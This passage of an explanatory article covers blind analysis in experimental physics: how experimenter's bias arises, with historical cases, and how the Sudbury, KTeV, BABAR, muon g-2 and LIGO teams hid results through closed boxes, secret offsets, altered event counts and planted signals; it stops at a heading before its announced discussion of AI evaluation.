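# Blind analysis: hiding results until the analysis is fixed, in physics and in AI evaluation

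## How knowing the answer biases an analysis

In a blind analysis, researchers cannot see their result until they have settled how to obtain it, which includes choosing the data, testing their software and estimating their errors. Particle physicists took up the practice around 1990, and cosmologists have since adopted it. It is meant to stop the answer from influencing the work that produces it. The risk exists wherever the people making a measurement have an opinion about how it should come out, whether they are physicists measuring a particle's mass or a company testing its own AI model.

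Physicists call the problem experimenter's bias. A researcher's own choices unintentionally shift a result towards what they expect or want. Fraud and instrument faults are separate problems.

### Dunnington's hidden angle

In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington carried out one of the earliest blind analyses in physics when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. Other physicists had already published values that disagreed. In a Caltech thesis, Campbell (1931) describes a gap of four times the stated error of one of the values. This gap led the physicist Raymond Birge to suggest that the ratio had two values, one for electrons inside atoms and one for free electrons. Dunnington could therefore have steered his result toward a well-known value, intentionally or not.

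In Dunnington's apparatus, the answer was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector (Roodman, 2003, *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*). He asked his machinist to make this angle about 340 degrees, without aiming for exactly that figure, and he did not measure it. Using 340 as a stand-in, he could take his data, work out every correction and estimate his errors. He measured the true angle and put it into the formula only when he was ready to publish. An angle one degree away from 340 would have moved the answer by about 0.3%, while the margin of error on his final value, 1.7571 ± 0.0015 in the units of the day (Kinsler, 1934), was less than 0.1%. Even a small uncertainty about the angle was therefore enough to keep him from steering towards a favourite number. He hid the angle from himself because, as he wrote in his paper, it is easy to "unconsciously work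 toward a certain value", for instance by looking for the corrections that shift the result the right way.

Dunnington's angle was a blinding key, the secret information needed to recover the true result from a hidden one. The freeze was the point after which he would make no more changes to his data selection, method or error estimates. Measuring the angle after the freeze was the unblinding, the step that reveals the true result.

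Blind analysis hides the result from the analyst until the analysis is fixed. A double-blind clinical trial instead hides who is getting the drug and who the placebo from the patients and the doctors who treat them, because either group might behave differently if it knew. Psychologists met a similar effect in 1907 with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do sums. Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever nobody in the room knew both numbers, because the horse had been picking up unconscious cues from the people watching. Electrons don't respond to such cues, so physicists don't need to hide anything from what they study. Even in a double-blind trial, the statisticians may be free to try several analyses while looking at the outcomes. Anonymous peer review hides the names of authors or referees, but it starts after the result exists, so it can't prevent bias in the choices that produced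 it.

### Tuning the cuts

*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005), the standard account of this bias, describes three ways it gets in. Analysts choose selection rules by their effect on the answer, keep or drop individual events, or stop looking for errors once the answer looks right.

A particle detector records a great many events, each the trace of a single collision or decay, and most have nothing to do with the process under study. Physicists discard the unwanted ones with cuts, which are rules that keep or reject an event according to a measured quantity such as its energy. For many cuts, a wide range of thresholds works about equally well, and the choice within that range is arbitrary. The answer still varies slightly with the threshold, because each threshold lets in a slightly different set of events. An analyst who watches the answer while adjusting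 the threshold can, in good faith, settle on a value that shifts the answer in a direction they welcome.

Small biases in an analysis can compound into a false signal. Suppose an analyst searches for a new particle in a region that holds 2,500 background events and no particle. The analyst applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the background, so about 872 events should survive (2,500 × 0.9¹⁰). Now suppose that tuning has made each cut keep 1% more events than it should, or 90.9% instead of 90%. The excesses multiply (1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.105), so about 963 events survive, which is 91 too many. The standard deviation (σ), the usual measure of random scatter, is roughly the square root of the expected count, here 29.5. The 91 extra events therefore look like a signal of about 3σ, and chance would produce an upward fluctuation that large only about once in 740 tries.

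When all the cuts are alike, Klein and Roodman's formula for the false signal is

S = (bᵐ − 1) × √(N × aᵐ)

where N is the number of events at the start, m the number of cuts, a the fraction that each cut truly keeps, and b the factor by which tuning inflates that fraction. With N = 2,500, m = 10, a = 0.9 and b = 1.01, S comes to 3.1.

They add that an average bias of 1% is not easy to reach. For the first cut, chance moves the number of surviving events by only about 15 in 2,250, or 0.7%, so an analyst would have to tune hard, start from a lucky upward fluctuation, or work where small changes in a threshold have large effects. A simulation in Oser (2010), *Blind Analyses*, a lecture at the University of British Columbia, illustrates the effect of milder tuning. An imaginary graduate student with about 2,500 events and ten measured quantities moves each threshold only between 0.88 and 0.92,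 keeping whichever value makes the signal largest. Oser ran this procedure on 1,000 simulated data sets that contained no signal. Tuning raised the average significance from zero to 1.1σ and the share of data sets showing a 3σ result from 0.2% to 4.5%. The average is well short of the 3σ in the worked example, but false alarms became about twenty times as common. The same thresholds would show no excess on average in new data, because the student had fitted them to chance fluctuations in one sample.

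### Keeping and dropping events

In a search for a very rare process, the result can depend on a handful of events, sometimes on one. Klein and Roodman think bias is perhaps most dangerous in this setting. Nearly every event has something odd about it if a physicist looks closely enough. A physicist who expects to see nothing will treat the oddity as a reason to discard the event, and will then publish a tighter limit on the rare process than the data justify. One who hopes for a discovery can ignore the oddity and may announce a signal that does not exist.

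Oser's example is the A2 meson, a short-lived particle. In the 1960s experimenters reported, with very high statistical significance, that the peak marking its mass was split in two, and theorists tried to explain why. But the experimenters had been discarding whole runs of data in which the split did not appear. Their detector was so complicated that they could find a fault with any run, and in practice they looked for faults when the split was missing.

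The line between biased analysis and cheating is not sharp. Jeng (2005), in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, discusses Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge by watching drops of oil. Millikan wrote that he had reported every drop from 60 consecutive days, but his notebooks show that he left a number of them out. Some came from runs with faulty equipment, and others failed consistency checks. He left out a few only because the charge was too far from the value he believed in, and Jeng thinks this crossed into fraud.

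### Stopping when the answer looks right

Most measurements have systematic errors, which push all the readings the same way and do not shrink with more data. A ruler that is slightly too short causes one. Physicists look for these errors and correct them, but they can't prove they have found them all, so they have to decide when to stop. If they stop because the number agrees with what they expected, their expectation has influenced the result. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and believe it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field.

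In an invented example, the true value of a quantity is 100, but the accepted value from earlier work is 104. A laboratory's first result contains a hidden error of +4, 0 or −4, each equally likely. If the result is 104, the laboratory publishes it because it agrees with the accepted value. Otherwise, the laboratory checks its work and has a 90% chance of finding and correcting any error.

| Hidden error | First result | Average published value if only surprising results are checked | Average published value if all results are checked |
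|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 104 | 104.0 | 100.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| −4 | 96 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| All cases | 100.0 | 101.2 | 100.0 |

Every correction in this example is genuine, and no one has left out data. Yet the published values average 101.2, and a third of all laboratories appear to confirm the wrong figure of 104. Only one in thirty publishes 96, which is just as wrong in the other direction. The bias comes from checking some results more than others. Without any checking, the average would be 100, though single results would scatter much more.

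Something like this may have happened to Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light and reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Jeng reports that Bell and Green later checked the calculations and found a wrong constant, logarithms to the wrong base and several unit errors. The corrected result differed from the theory by 10%. Jeng suggests that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their arithmetic if the errors had moved their result away from the theory. This is a guess about their state of mind, but a reasonable one. Similarly, *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes computer science researchers who readily accept an experiment in which their modified system runs faster, but inspect every step when it runs slower.

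Roodman argues that agreement with earlier results or with theory gives no real information about whether an analysis is internally correct. That seems too strong, since a result that contradicts a very well-established value is more often wrong than right. But this does not make agreement a reason to stop checking.

### The evidence from past measurements

It is much easier to show that knowing the answer could bias an analysis than that it did. Some of the clearest figures come from psychology, where a machine can record the same events as the observer. Jeng cites a 1978 review by Rosenthal of 21 such studies, with about 140,000 observations by more than 300 observers. About two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the half expected from unbiased observers.

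Individual cases in physics suggest that knowing the expected answer can bias a result. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured g, a number that relates the magnetism of iron to the angular momentum of its electrons. Their theory gave 1, and they found 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2. Around the same time the American scientist Barnett, working independently, had found 2.0 and 2.3. After he heard about their work, he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. Faulty equipment alone does not easily explain why his results moved away from a value close to the correct one.

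Around 1980 Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small niobium spheres and found values very close to plus and minus one third of the electron's charge, as if the spheres carried free quarks. Other experimenters could not find any. At the suggestion of the physicist Luis Alvarez, the group then did a blind analysis, adding a random number to the data and learning what it was only after finishing the calculations. This time the charges came out at 0.19 and 0.25, which fit no major theory. Jeng writes that the group reworked its original data, whereas Oser says it used a new set. Only a second analysis of the same data would rule out a change in the apparatus as the reason for the new result.

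For a broader test, physicists have looked at quantities that many laboratories measured over many years. Klein and Roodman call the speed of light perhaps the classic example. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 agree with one another but lie 17 kilometres per second below the true value of roughly 299,792, which is several times their stated errors. The four experiments used different techniques, so a shared instrumental fault is less likely. Looking back in 1957, Birge described an investigator who hunts for errors until the result comes close to the accepted value and then stops.

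Klein and Roodman also examined four quantities from particle physics: the lifetimes of the neutron and of a particle called the K-short, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that describes how neutrons decay. They compared each measurement with the published average at the time and with the average accepted in 2004. For each comparison, they calculated chi-squared by dividing each measurement's distance from the average by its stated uncertainty, squaring the results and adding them up. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, each measurement contributes about 1, so the total should be close to the number of independent measurements, known as the degrees of freedom. With 83 degrees of freedom, chance moves the total by about 13 either way.

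The measurements had a chi-squared of 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom around the averages of their own day, and 249.7 for about 82 around the 2004 averages. They were therefore closer to what physicists believed at the time than to the better values that came later. Unbiased measurements should, if anything, tend to be closer to the later averages, because the older averages have larger errors.

Both totals are well above their degrees of freedom, though, which points to a separate problem with the uncertainties. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that physicists consistently understate their errors. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, analysed 41,000 measurements from several fields and found that two particle-physics measurements of the same quantity differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in 2.4% of cases, where the bell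 curve predicts fewer than one in a million. A single measurement ten standard deviations out adds 100 to a chi-squared, so a few bad ones could account for much of the excess. But understated errors alone would inflate both totals by a similar factor, so they would not explain why one is nearly twice the other.

Klein and Roodman call their sample biased because they picked the four quantities themselves. They also offer explanations other than analyst bias. Laboratories may have used the same technique and neglected the same effect, or physicists may not yet have known of a correction that would have moved all the older values towards the modern ones. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, points out that the big shifts in these histories coincide with large gains in accuracy, and he concludes that a radical change of technique caused them. But the timing is also consistent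 with bias. An analyst who stops looking for errors too early can hide an error only about as large as the measurement's uncertainty, so a biased consensus would tend to last until a much more precise method came along.

Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published years apart, while medical measurements show no such pattern. He attributes this to "expectations or common methodologies" and cannot tell which. He also found that in exercises where many laboratories measure the same sample without knowing the expected value or each other's results, 12% of pairs disagree by more than five times their combined uncertainty, a far larger share than in particle physics. This would be expected if knowing the answer makes results agree more closely, but many of these exercises are in analytical chemistry or toxicology, where the measurements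 may be harder.

*Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (Husain, de Grijs and Bono, 2026) collects 143 published values for the share of helium in the matter that the Big Bang produced. The values from one major method shift around 2006 and again around 2012, then settle into a narrow band. Six results from separate data sets, published between 2018 and 2022, cluster around 0.245 to 0.247. The shift around 2012 coincided with a precise prediction from Planck satellite data that was close to that range, but researchers were also adopting better atomic data and a new spectral line. Husain and colleagues stress that convergence alone is no evidence of bias, since better methods should bring results together. They also found that many of the older values reuse a few sets of observations, so the collection contains fewer than 143 independent measurements.

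Klein and Roodman concede that nobody can say conclusively whether bias has affected past results. They argue for blinding because a physicist can estimate the size of an ordinary systematic error and widen the stated uncertainty to cover it, but can't do the same for experimenter's bias, so the only defence is to prevent it. Golub takes the same concession as a reason not to adopt blinding in physics, because hiding results has drawbacks and the problem "may be non-existent". His objection has most force where hiding the answer gets in the way of the work. It has less force in a case like Dunnington's, where hiding the answer only meant measuring one angle at the end instead of at the beginning.

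## Methods of hiding a result in particle physics

Dunnington could hide his answer by leaving one angle unmeasured, because none of his other work needed its exact value. A small laboratory experiment can still hide its result by withholding one number. In 1985 a group at the University of California at Irvine tested whether gravity weakens with the square of distance, by measuring how strongly nearby weights twisted a suspended balance. They used a 43-gram mass 5 centimetres away and a pair of 7.3-kilogram masses 105 centimetres away, arranged so that Newton's law predicted almost no change in the twist when the masses moved to opposite positions. According to Klein and Roodman, the group knew the small mass only to within 1%, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure until the group had finished the analysis. The group was looking for departures from Newton's law as small as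 one part in 10,000, so an uncertainty of 1% was a hundred times too large for them to see whether the law had held.

Large particle detectors seldom have such a convenient quantity. Physicists must measure most of a detector's properties early to calibrate it, and hiding any single property is unlikely to conceal the answer. They therefore hide something else, depending on the kind of measurement.

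### The closed box

In a search for a very rare process, the simplest protection is to hide the region of the data where a signal would appear. Physicists on experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory introduced this method around 1990. They were looking for a decay in which a neutral kaon, an unstable particle, turns into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, does not predict this decay, so even one convincing event would have mattered. Roodman puts the experiment's sensitivity at one event in 10¹¹ kaon decays.

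The physicists used two numbers to describe each candidate event. One was the mass of the parent particle, calculated from the energies and momenta of the muon and the electron. For a real signal, it would equal the kaon's mass. The other was the pair's combined sideways momentum relative to the kaon's path, which would be close to zero if the decay had produced nothing else. A real signal therefore had to fall in a small area on a plot of these two numbers, and the physicists hid every event in a box around that area.

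Most of the background came from a common decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion turned into a muon in flight. The neutrino escapes the detector with some of the energy, so the measured mass of these events tends to be too low, which puts them outside the box. The physicists adjusted their many cuts using events with a sideways momentum above 12 MeV/c, well away from the signal area. They opened the box only after fixing the cuts, found it empty, and published an upper limit on how often the decay they were looking for can happen.

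If an experiment would record μ events on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 10% at μ = 2.3. If the box is empty and there is no background, physicists can therefore exclude, at 90% confidence, any rate that would have produced more than 2.3 events on average. With one event in the box, the limit is 3.9 events, so an analyst who finds a reason to throw out that event makes the published limit about 40% tighter.

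Klein and Roodman set two conditions for hiding a signal box. Physicists must know beforehand where the signal would appear, and they must be able to estimate the background in the box without looking inside it. E791 met both, since the kaon's mass determined where the signal would appear and the neighbouring events showed how the background behaved. Klein and Roodman also recommend drawing the box somewhat larger than the expected signal. Analysts can then shrink the final signal region to get the best ratio of signal to background while they are still blind, but they can't enlarge it beyond the box.

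The first condition rules out this method for most searches for new particles. A new particle appears as a bump in a plot of masses, and nobody knows beforehand where the bump will be, so there is no obvious place to put the box. Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to experimenter's bias.

Physicists can also be wrong about where to look. Klein and Roodman quote the physicist Burton Richter's recollection of searching for the decay of a pion into an electron and a neutrino. An earlier experiment had set a limit of about one in a million on the decay's rate, so his group put all its effort into reducing background. Then they heard that physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had seen the decay at a rate of around one in 10,000. Richter switched from delayed events to prompt ones and found that "the signal was right there". A closed box can lead to the same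 mistake, because analysts can spend months on background details without seeing a large signal. Klein and Roodman think that leaving part of the data fully open would have exposed the mistake.

### A secret offset

To measure a single quantity precisely, analysts have to study the signal events themselves, so they hide only the final number. In the late 1990s, the KTeV collaboration at Fermilab hid its result by having its fitting program add a secret constant to it.

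KTeV measured a quantity called ε′/ε (epsilon prime over epsilon), which describes a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter in kaon decays. The physicists obtained it from four decay rates. Long-lived and short-lived kaons can each decay into two neutral pions or two charged ones, and

(long-lived rate ÷ short-lived rate, neutral pions) ÷ (long-lived rate ÷ short-lived rate, charged pions) = 1 − 6 × ε′/ε

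If ε′/ε is 20 × 10⁻⁴, this double ratio is 0.988. KTeV wanted to measure ε′/ε to within 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁴. One correction, for kaons that the detector missed, was about 10%, and the team had to know it to about 0.1%. The team had many decisions like this to make, and could have steered them towards an earlier result or a prediction. Two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5 standard deviations, and theorists' estimates ranged from a few times 10⁻⁴ to perhaps 15 × 10⁻⁴.

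The program therefore reported a disguised number:

ε′/ε (hidden) = s × ε′/ε + C

Here s is either +1 or −1, and C is a constant. A random-number generator chose both values, and the analysts did not know them. In an invented example, the generator picks s = −1 and C = −47 × 10⁻⁴.

| Stage of the analysis | True value from the fit | Value on the analysts' screen |
|---|---|---|
| First fit | 20 | −67 |
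| After a better correction for missed kaons | 23 | −70 |
| After loosening one cut | 22 | −69 |

The analysts can see that the correction moved the result by 3 and the new cut moved it back by 1. They need the sizes of these shifts to estimate their systematic errors, and the disguise doesn't change them. But they can't tell whether the correction raised or lowered the true value, or whether it brought them closer to a theorist's prediction. After the freeze they learn the blinding key, s and C, and solve for the answer: (−69 + 47) ÷ (−1) = 22.

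The constant C must come from a wide enough range to hide the result. KTeV drew it from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 × 10⁻⁴, several times the spread of the earlier measurements and predictions. If an analyst's own estimate of the answer has a standard deviation of about 8 × 10⁻⁴, seeing the disguised number reduces it only to 7.9 × 10⁻⁴, even if she knows s. If the width of C had been 2 × 10⁻⁴, her standard deviation would have fallen to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the disguise would have been nearly useless.

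Because of the offset, the team could compare data with simulation for neutral pions and for charged pions separately, but could not combine the two, since the double ratio reveals the answer. This did little harm because KTeV's two analyses were almost completely separate. The method also relies on good faith, since analysts could have worked out the answer if they had wanted to.

A team can put the offset into the apparatus instead of the software. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes how physicists at a Japanese accelerator laboratory hide the frequency of the microwaves they apply to muonium, an atom made of a positive muon and an electron. A program picks a random offset of up to 8 kilohertz in either direction, adds it to the frequency the operator enters, and turns off the generator's frequency display. The range is much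 wider than the precision they want, but narrow enough that the strength of the microwaves barely changes. At the end of the run, the team deposits the encrypted offset with someone outside the collaboration. The experiment measures two frequencies, and the difference between them gives a second result, the ratio of the muon's magnetic strength to the proton's. The program draws a separate offset for each frequency because a shared one would cancel in the subtraction and reveal the second result.

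### Plots that give the answer away

An offset hides a number, but a graph may still show the same information. Physicists on the BABAR experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center faced this problem when they measured sin2β, another quantity that describes a difference between matter and antimatter. Other measurements already suggested a value of about 0.7.

BABAR's accelerator produced pairs of B mesons. For the measurement, one meson in the pair had to decay in a way open to both the B⁰ and its antiparticle, the anti-B⁰. The decay of the other meson showed whether it was a B⁰ or an anti-B⁰, and the physicists tagged the event accordingly. They then measured Δt, the time between the two decays, which can be positive or negative. If matter and antimatter behave differently, events with one tag tend to have positive Δt and events with the other tend to have negative Δt, with a stronger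 tendency for larger sin2β.

The physicists hid the fitted value of sin2β with KTeV's formula. But they also had to look at the decay times, to check that the mathematical curve in their fit described the data properly. Anyone who saw the two sets of events plotted separately could see how far they leaned. For their plots they therefore replaced the real time with

Δt (hidden) = s × tag × Δt + offset

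where the tag is +1 for B⁰ and −1 for anti-B⁰, and both s and the offset are secret. Suppose s is +1 and the offset is 0.7 picoseconds (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second). A B⁰ event with a time of +2 picoseconds and an anti-B⁰ event with a time of −2 both end up at 2.7. Multiplying by the tag flips one set of events over, so that the two nearly lie on top of each other and the difference between them vanishes. The combined set still leans to one side of zero, but the offset hides where zero is. A perfectly smooth curve would still look lopsided, and Klein and Roodman rely on the scatter in a limited sample to mask this.

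BABAR's physicists plotted only the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted curve, because drawing the curve through the data would have revealed the hidden result. Residuals are enough to show a bad fit. The fit itself used the real times. This method works when only one or two plots would reveal the result. Galaxy surveys are harder to blind because the result shows up in many plots at once, so cosmologists hide it in stages.

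### Spoiling the count

When an experiment's result is essentially a count of events, adding an offset to the final figure doesn't hide it, because the analysts can count the events themselves. A closed box would keep them from studying the events at all. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, in a Canadian mine, instead gave its analysts a data set with the wrong number of events.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory held about a thousand tonnes of heavy water, in which hydrogen nuclei carry an extra neutron. Neutrinos from the Sun sometimes break up one of these nuclei and release the neutron. All three types of neutrino can do this, so the number of neutrons gives the total flow of solar neutrinos. In the second phase, the physicists dissolved two tonnes of salt in the water to make neutrons easier to detect. They had already published a total from the first phase and did not want it to influence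 the second.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory team disguised its measurement of the flow of solar neutrinos in three ways. First, it added neutrons that didn't come from solar neutrinos. Cosmic rays send muons through the detector, and these knock neutrons loose, so the analysis normally discards everything in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the blind analysis, the team kept the data from a small part of those 20 seconds, of secret position and width, chosen to add about as many neutrons as it expected from solar neutrinos. Second, it removed an unknown fraction of all events. Klein and Roodman give this fraction as 20–40%, while the collaboration's own paper, *Measurement of the Total Active 8B Solar Neutrino Flux* (Ahmed, Anthony and colleagues), gives it as under 30%. Third, the team multiplied the probability that a neutrino releases a neutron by an unknown factor. The physicists need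 this probability to convert the neutron count into a flow of neutrinos.

Leaving out background and that third factor, the number of neutrons the analysts see is

seen = (1 − f) × (N + A)

where N is the number of neutrons from the Sun's neutrinos, A the number added and f the fraction removed. Ahmed and colleagues eventually found N to be about 1,344. If A had been 1,000 and f 25%, the analysts would have seen 1,758. They would have seen the same number with N = 1,811, A = 700 and f = 30%, or with N = 1,011, A = 1,500 and f = 30%.

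Adding events alone would not have been enough, because the analysts would have known that the true count could not exceed the one they saw. If that count looked low, they might have searched harder for reasons the detector was missing neutrons than for extra sources of background. With events also removed, they could not infer from a low count that the true count was low.

The method works only if the added events look like real ones. To check this, the Sudbury physicists compared the energies of the muon-induced neutrons with those of neutrons from a radioactive californium source and from a simulation, and found them nearly identical. Klein and Roodman also warn that in experiments where events are related in time, removing single events leaves gaps that distort the pattern, so researchers should remove whole blocks of data instead.

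After the freeze, the team restored the missing events, removed the added ones and reran the analysis. It measured a flow of 5.21 ± 0.27 (random) ± 0.38 (systematic) million neutrinos per square centimetre per second. To allow comparison with earlier results, the team also calculated the flow assuming a standard energy spectrum and got 4.90, compared with 5.09 in the first phase. Because the analysts could not see how close they were to the earlier result, this agreement is better evidence than it would be in an open analysis. However, both phases used the same detector, so they could have shared a systematic error.

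In its third phase, the collaboration again added and removed unknown numbers of events, according to *Measurement of the Solar Neutrino Flux with an Array of Neutron Detectors* (2008). It also left one month of data open so that analysts could tune their cuts on unaltered data.

### Teams blind to each other

Many collaborations give the same data to several teams and compare their answers. This is a good way to find mistakes, but it doesn't prevent experimenter's bias, because if one team announces a number first, the others may work towards it. Klein and Roodman recommend giving each team its own secret offset, so that no team can compare its answer with another's. When the teams finish, they switch to a common offset. They can then check whether they agree and look into any differences while the true value stays hidden.

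Physicists developed this approach in measurements of the muon's magnetism. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and, like it, behaves as a small magnet. Its strength as a magnet depends on a number called g, which is slightly more than 2. The excess depends on every kind of particle, including any not yet discovered, so measuring it precisely tests the Standard Model. In the experiment, muons circle in a magnetic field while the direction of their magnetism slowly turns relative to their path. Physicists measure the frequency of this turning (ωa) and the frequency at which protons wobble in the same field (ωp), which gives the field's strength. They calculate the excess from the ratio of the two frequencies and constants known from other experiments.

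At Brookhaven, one group analysed the frequency ωa and another the frequency ωp, and each hid its own result with an offset. Calculating the muon's magnetism required both results, which the groups combined only when both had finished. Klein and Roodman count dividing the work as blinding only when, as here, no group can calculate a meaningful answer by itself. Several analysts worked independently within each group. According to the review *Muon g-2*, each presented intermediate results with a private offset, and the group moved to a shared offset once the analyses seemed consistent. Nobody could guess the offsets, because the expected frequencies were uncertain by many parts per million, far more than the final error.

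The Brookhaven result differed from the theoretical prediction, and the gap grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as theorists improved their calculations. Physicists repeated the experiment at Fermilab, partly to find out whether the gap was real. Everyone in the collaboration knew both the earlier measurement and the prediction, so they took more care over blinding than any of the teams described so far.

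The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab hid its result by secretly changing the frequency of a clock. Detectors around the ring record the particles into which the muons decay, and electronics time each signal by counting the ticks of a master clock that nominally runs at 40 megahertz. Before each run of data-taking, someone set the clock to a slightly different, secret frequency. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 megahertz, which is 25 to 75 parts per million too slow. Suppose the clock really ran at 39.998 megahertz. Analysts who assumed 40 would take each tick to be slightly shorter than it was, so if the muon frequency they were measuring was 229,100 hertz, their result would be about 11.5 hertz too high. The disagreement they were investigating, between an earlier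 measurement at Brookhaven and theory, was much smaller than this error, at 2.4 parts per million or about half a hertz.

Two people outside the collaboration knew the clock's real setting, according to *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022). The Fermilab thesis *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) describes how staff covered and locked the crate that held the clock, and how scientists from outside the experiment checked it every week. If the clock had drifted, the data would have been spoiled and the team could not have detected it. A second, independent clock, also secretly set, helped the collaboration monitor the main clock's stability while staying blind.

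The clock hid the answer from everyone, but it did not hide the teams' answers from one another, since they all used the same clock. Each team therefore added an offset in its software. The formula, in *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021), is

ωa = ω(ref) × [1 − (R − ΔR) × 10⁻⁶]

where ω(ref) is a fixed reference frequency, R is the number that the team's fit produces, in parts per million, and ΔR is the secret offset. Each team typed in a phrase of its choice. A standard program turned the phrase into the starting point for a random-number generator, which picked ΔR from a range of about 24 either way, without showing it. The same phrase always gave the same offset, so a team could rerun its analysis for months and see its own changes consistently.

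Suppose two teams' fits would give 40.0 and 40.2 without any software offset. With separate offsets of 11.3 and −6.8, the teams see 51.3 and 33.4, and neither learns anything from the other's number. When both change to a common offset of 3.0, they see 43.0 and 43.2. They now know that they differ by 0.2 and can look for the reason, but they still don't know the results without the offset.

Five teams analyzed the last three years of data, using four methods to reconstruct events from the detector signals. Each team finished its analysis, and independent reviewers checked the details and error estimates, before the teams moved to a common offset. Aguillard and colleagues also found that the experiment's earlier published results needed three corrections, one of them for a sign error, and all three shifted the earlier values in the same direction. The collaboration settled these corrections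 before unblinding the new data, so nobody could accept or reject them based on whether they made the old and new results agree.

The collaboration held its unblinding meeting on 20 May 2025, according to a talk by Lusiani (2025), and published the result on 3 June. The combined Fermilab value for the muon's magnetic anomaly, which is half the excess of g over 2, is 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. The clock's secret setting could fall anywhere in a range about 400 times as wide as this uncertainty. Results from the three periods of data-taking agree, and the teams could not have steered later results towards earlier ones, because the clock had a new secret setting each time. The measurement now agrees with the revised prediction that theorists published in 2025, though predictions based on electron–positron collision data still conflict with one another.

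### Signals planted to test the analysts

LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, look for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. The detectors pick them up as minute changes in the distance between mirrors. Before 2015 nobody had detected a gravitational wave directly, so the analysts did not know how they would behave when a real signal came, or whether their procedures would recognise it. To test this, they agreed that a few selected members could secretly add false signals to the data, a practice called blind injection. These members might add none, one or several, and a sealed envelope held the details.

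On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors and more weakly in Virgo. Within minutes, scientists on duty recognised the rising tone expected from two dense stars or black holes spiralling into each other. They knew it might be false but treated it as real, and sent alerts to robotic telescopes and to the Swift space telescope, which photographed the part of the sky where the signal seemed to come from. This was near the constellation Canis Major, so they named the event the Big Dog.

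According to LIGO, teams spent the next six months doing the work a real discovery would have required. They estimated that detector noise would produce such a coincidence by chance once in 7,000 years. They searched for instrument faults that could have affected sites thousands of kilometres apart and found none. They then wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection of gravitational waves. Members later recalled in Nautilus that they had argued over every word of the title, with some colleagues willing to claim only "evidence" and others wanting to be bolder. An independent committee checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish.

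The envelope was opened on 14 March 2011 at a meeting in Arcadia, California, with about 300 people in the room and another 100 on a video link. It revealed that the signal was false. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) explains that the selected members had produced it by moving the detectors' mirrors in a coordinated way, so it had passed through the real instruments and not just the software. The teams then removed it from the data before publishing their results.

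The details in the envelope also differed from the analysts' results. They had found two black holes near Canis Major, but the planted signal represented a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. Within hours they traced both differences to the software that had created the signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and made a sign error in the signal for one detector. When the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right values. Before the envelope was opened, nobody could have told the errors from features of a real event.

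Unlike an offset or a closed box, a blind injection lets analysts see the signal and all its properties but hides whether it is real. Weinstein (2017), a member of the LIGO collaboration, describes the effect in the talk *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*. Scientists hoping for a Nobel Prize had reason to doubt the signal, and those who felt sure it was a drill had reason to take it seriously. He thinks the main benefit was that the collaboration agreed for the first time on how much evidence it would need to claim a discovery.

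This uncertainty did not stop analysts from tuning their cuts to favour a particular event, so they also used a version of the closed box. A real wave reaches the two LIGO sites within 10 milliseconds of each other. If analysts shift one detector's record by a tenth of a second or more, any coincidences that remain must be accidental. They tuned their cuts and estimated the background on the shifted data before looking at the unshifted data. Weinstein admits that the box is not fully closed. Astronomers need an alert within a couple of minutes to catch a fading flash of light, so someone has to look at candidate events long before the analysis is final.

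Planted signals also have to be revealed at the right time and properly recorded. In an earlier exercise (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence*, 2010), the teams rejected a planted signal because it fell in a period of high seismic activity at one site. The organisers revealed it before the analysts had looked through the events removed for such reasons, so the follow-up procedure for those events was never tested blind. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (*GW070605*, 2026) reanalysed LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging in June 2007, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion years. It was a test signal missing from the public list, and they found it only in a record of the commands sent to one of the detector's mirrors.

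The exercises also affected how members responded to the first real detection, in September 2015. No injection team was operating then, but Weinstein recalls that many members did not believe this. They searched the data channel used for planted signals, found nothing there, and then considered whether a rogue insider could have faked the event and hidden the evidence.

### Hiding as little as possible

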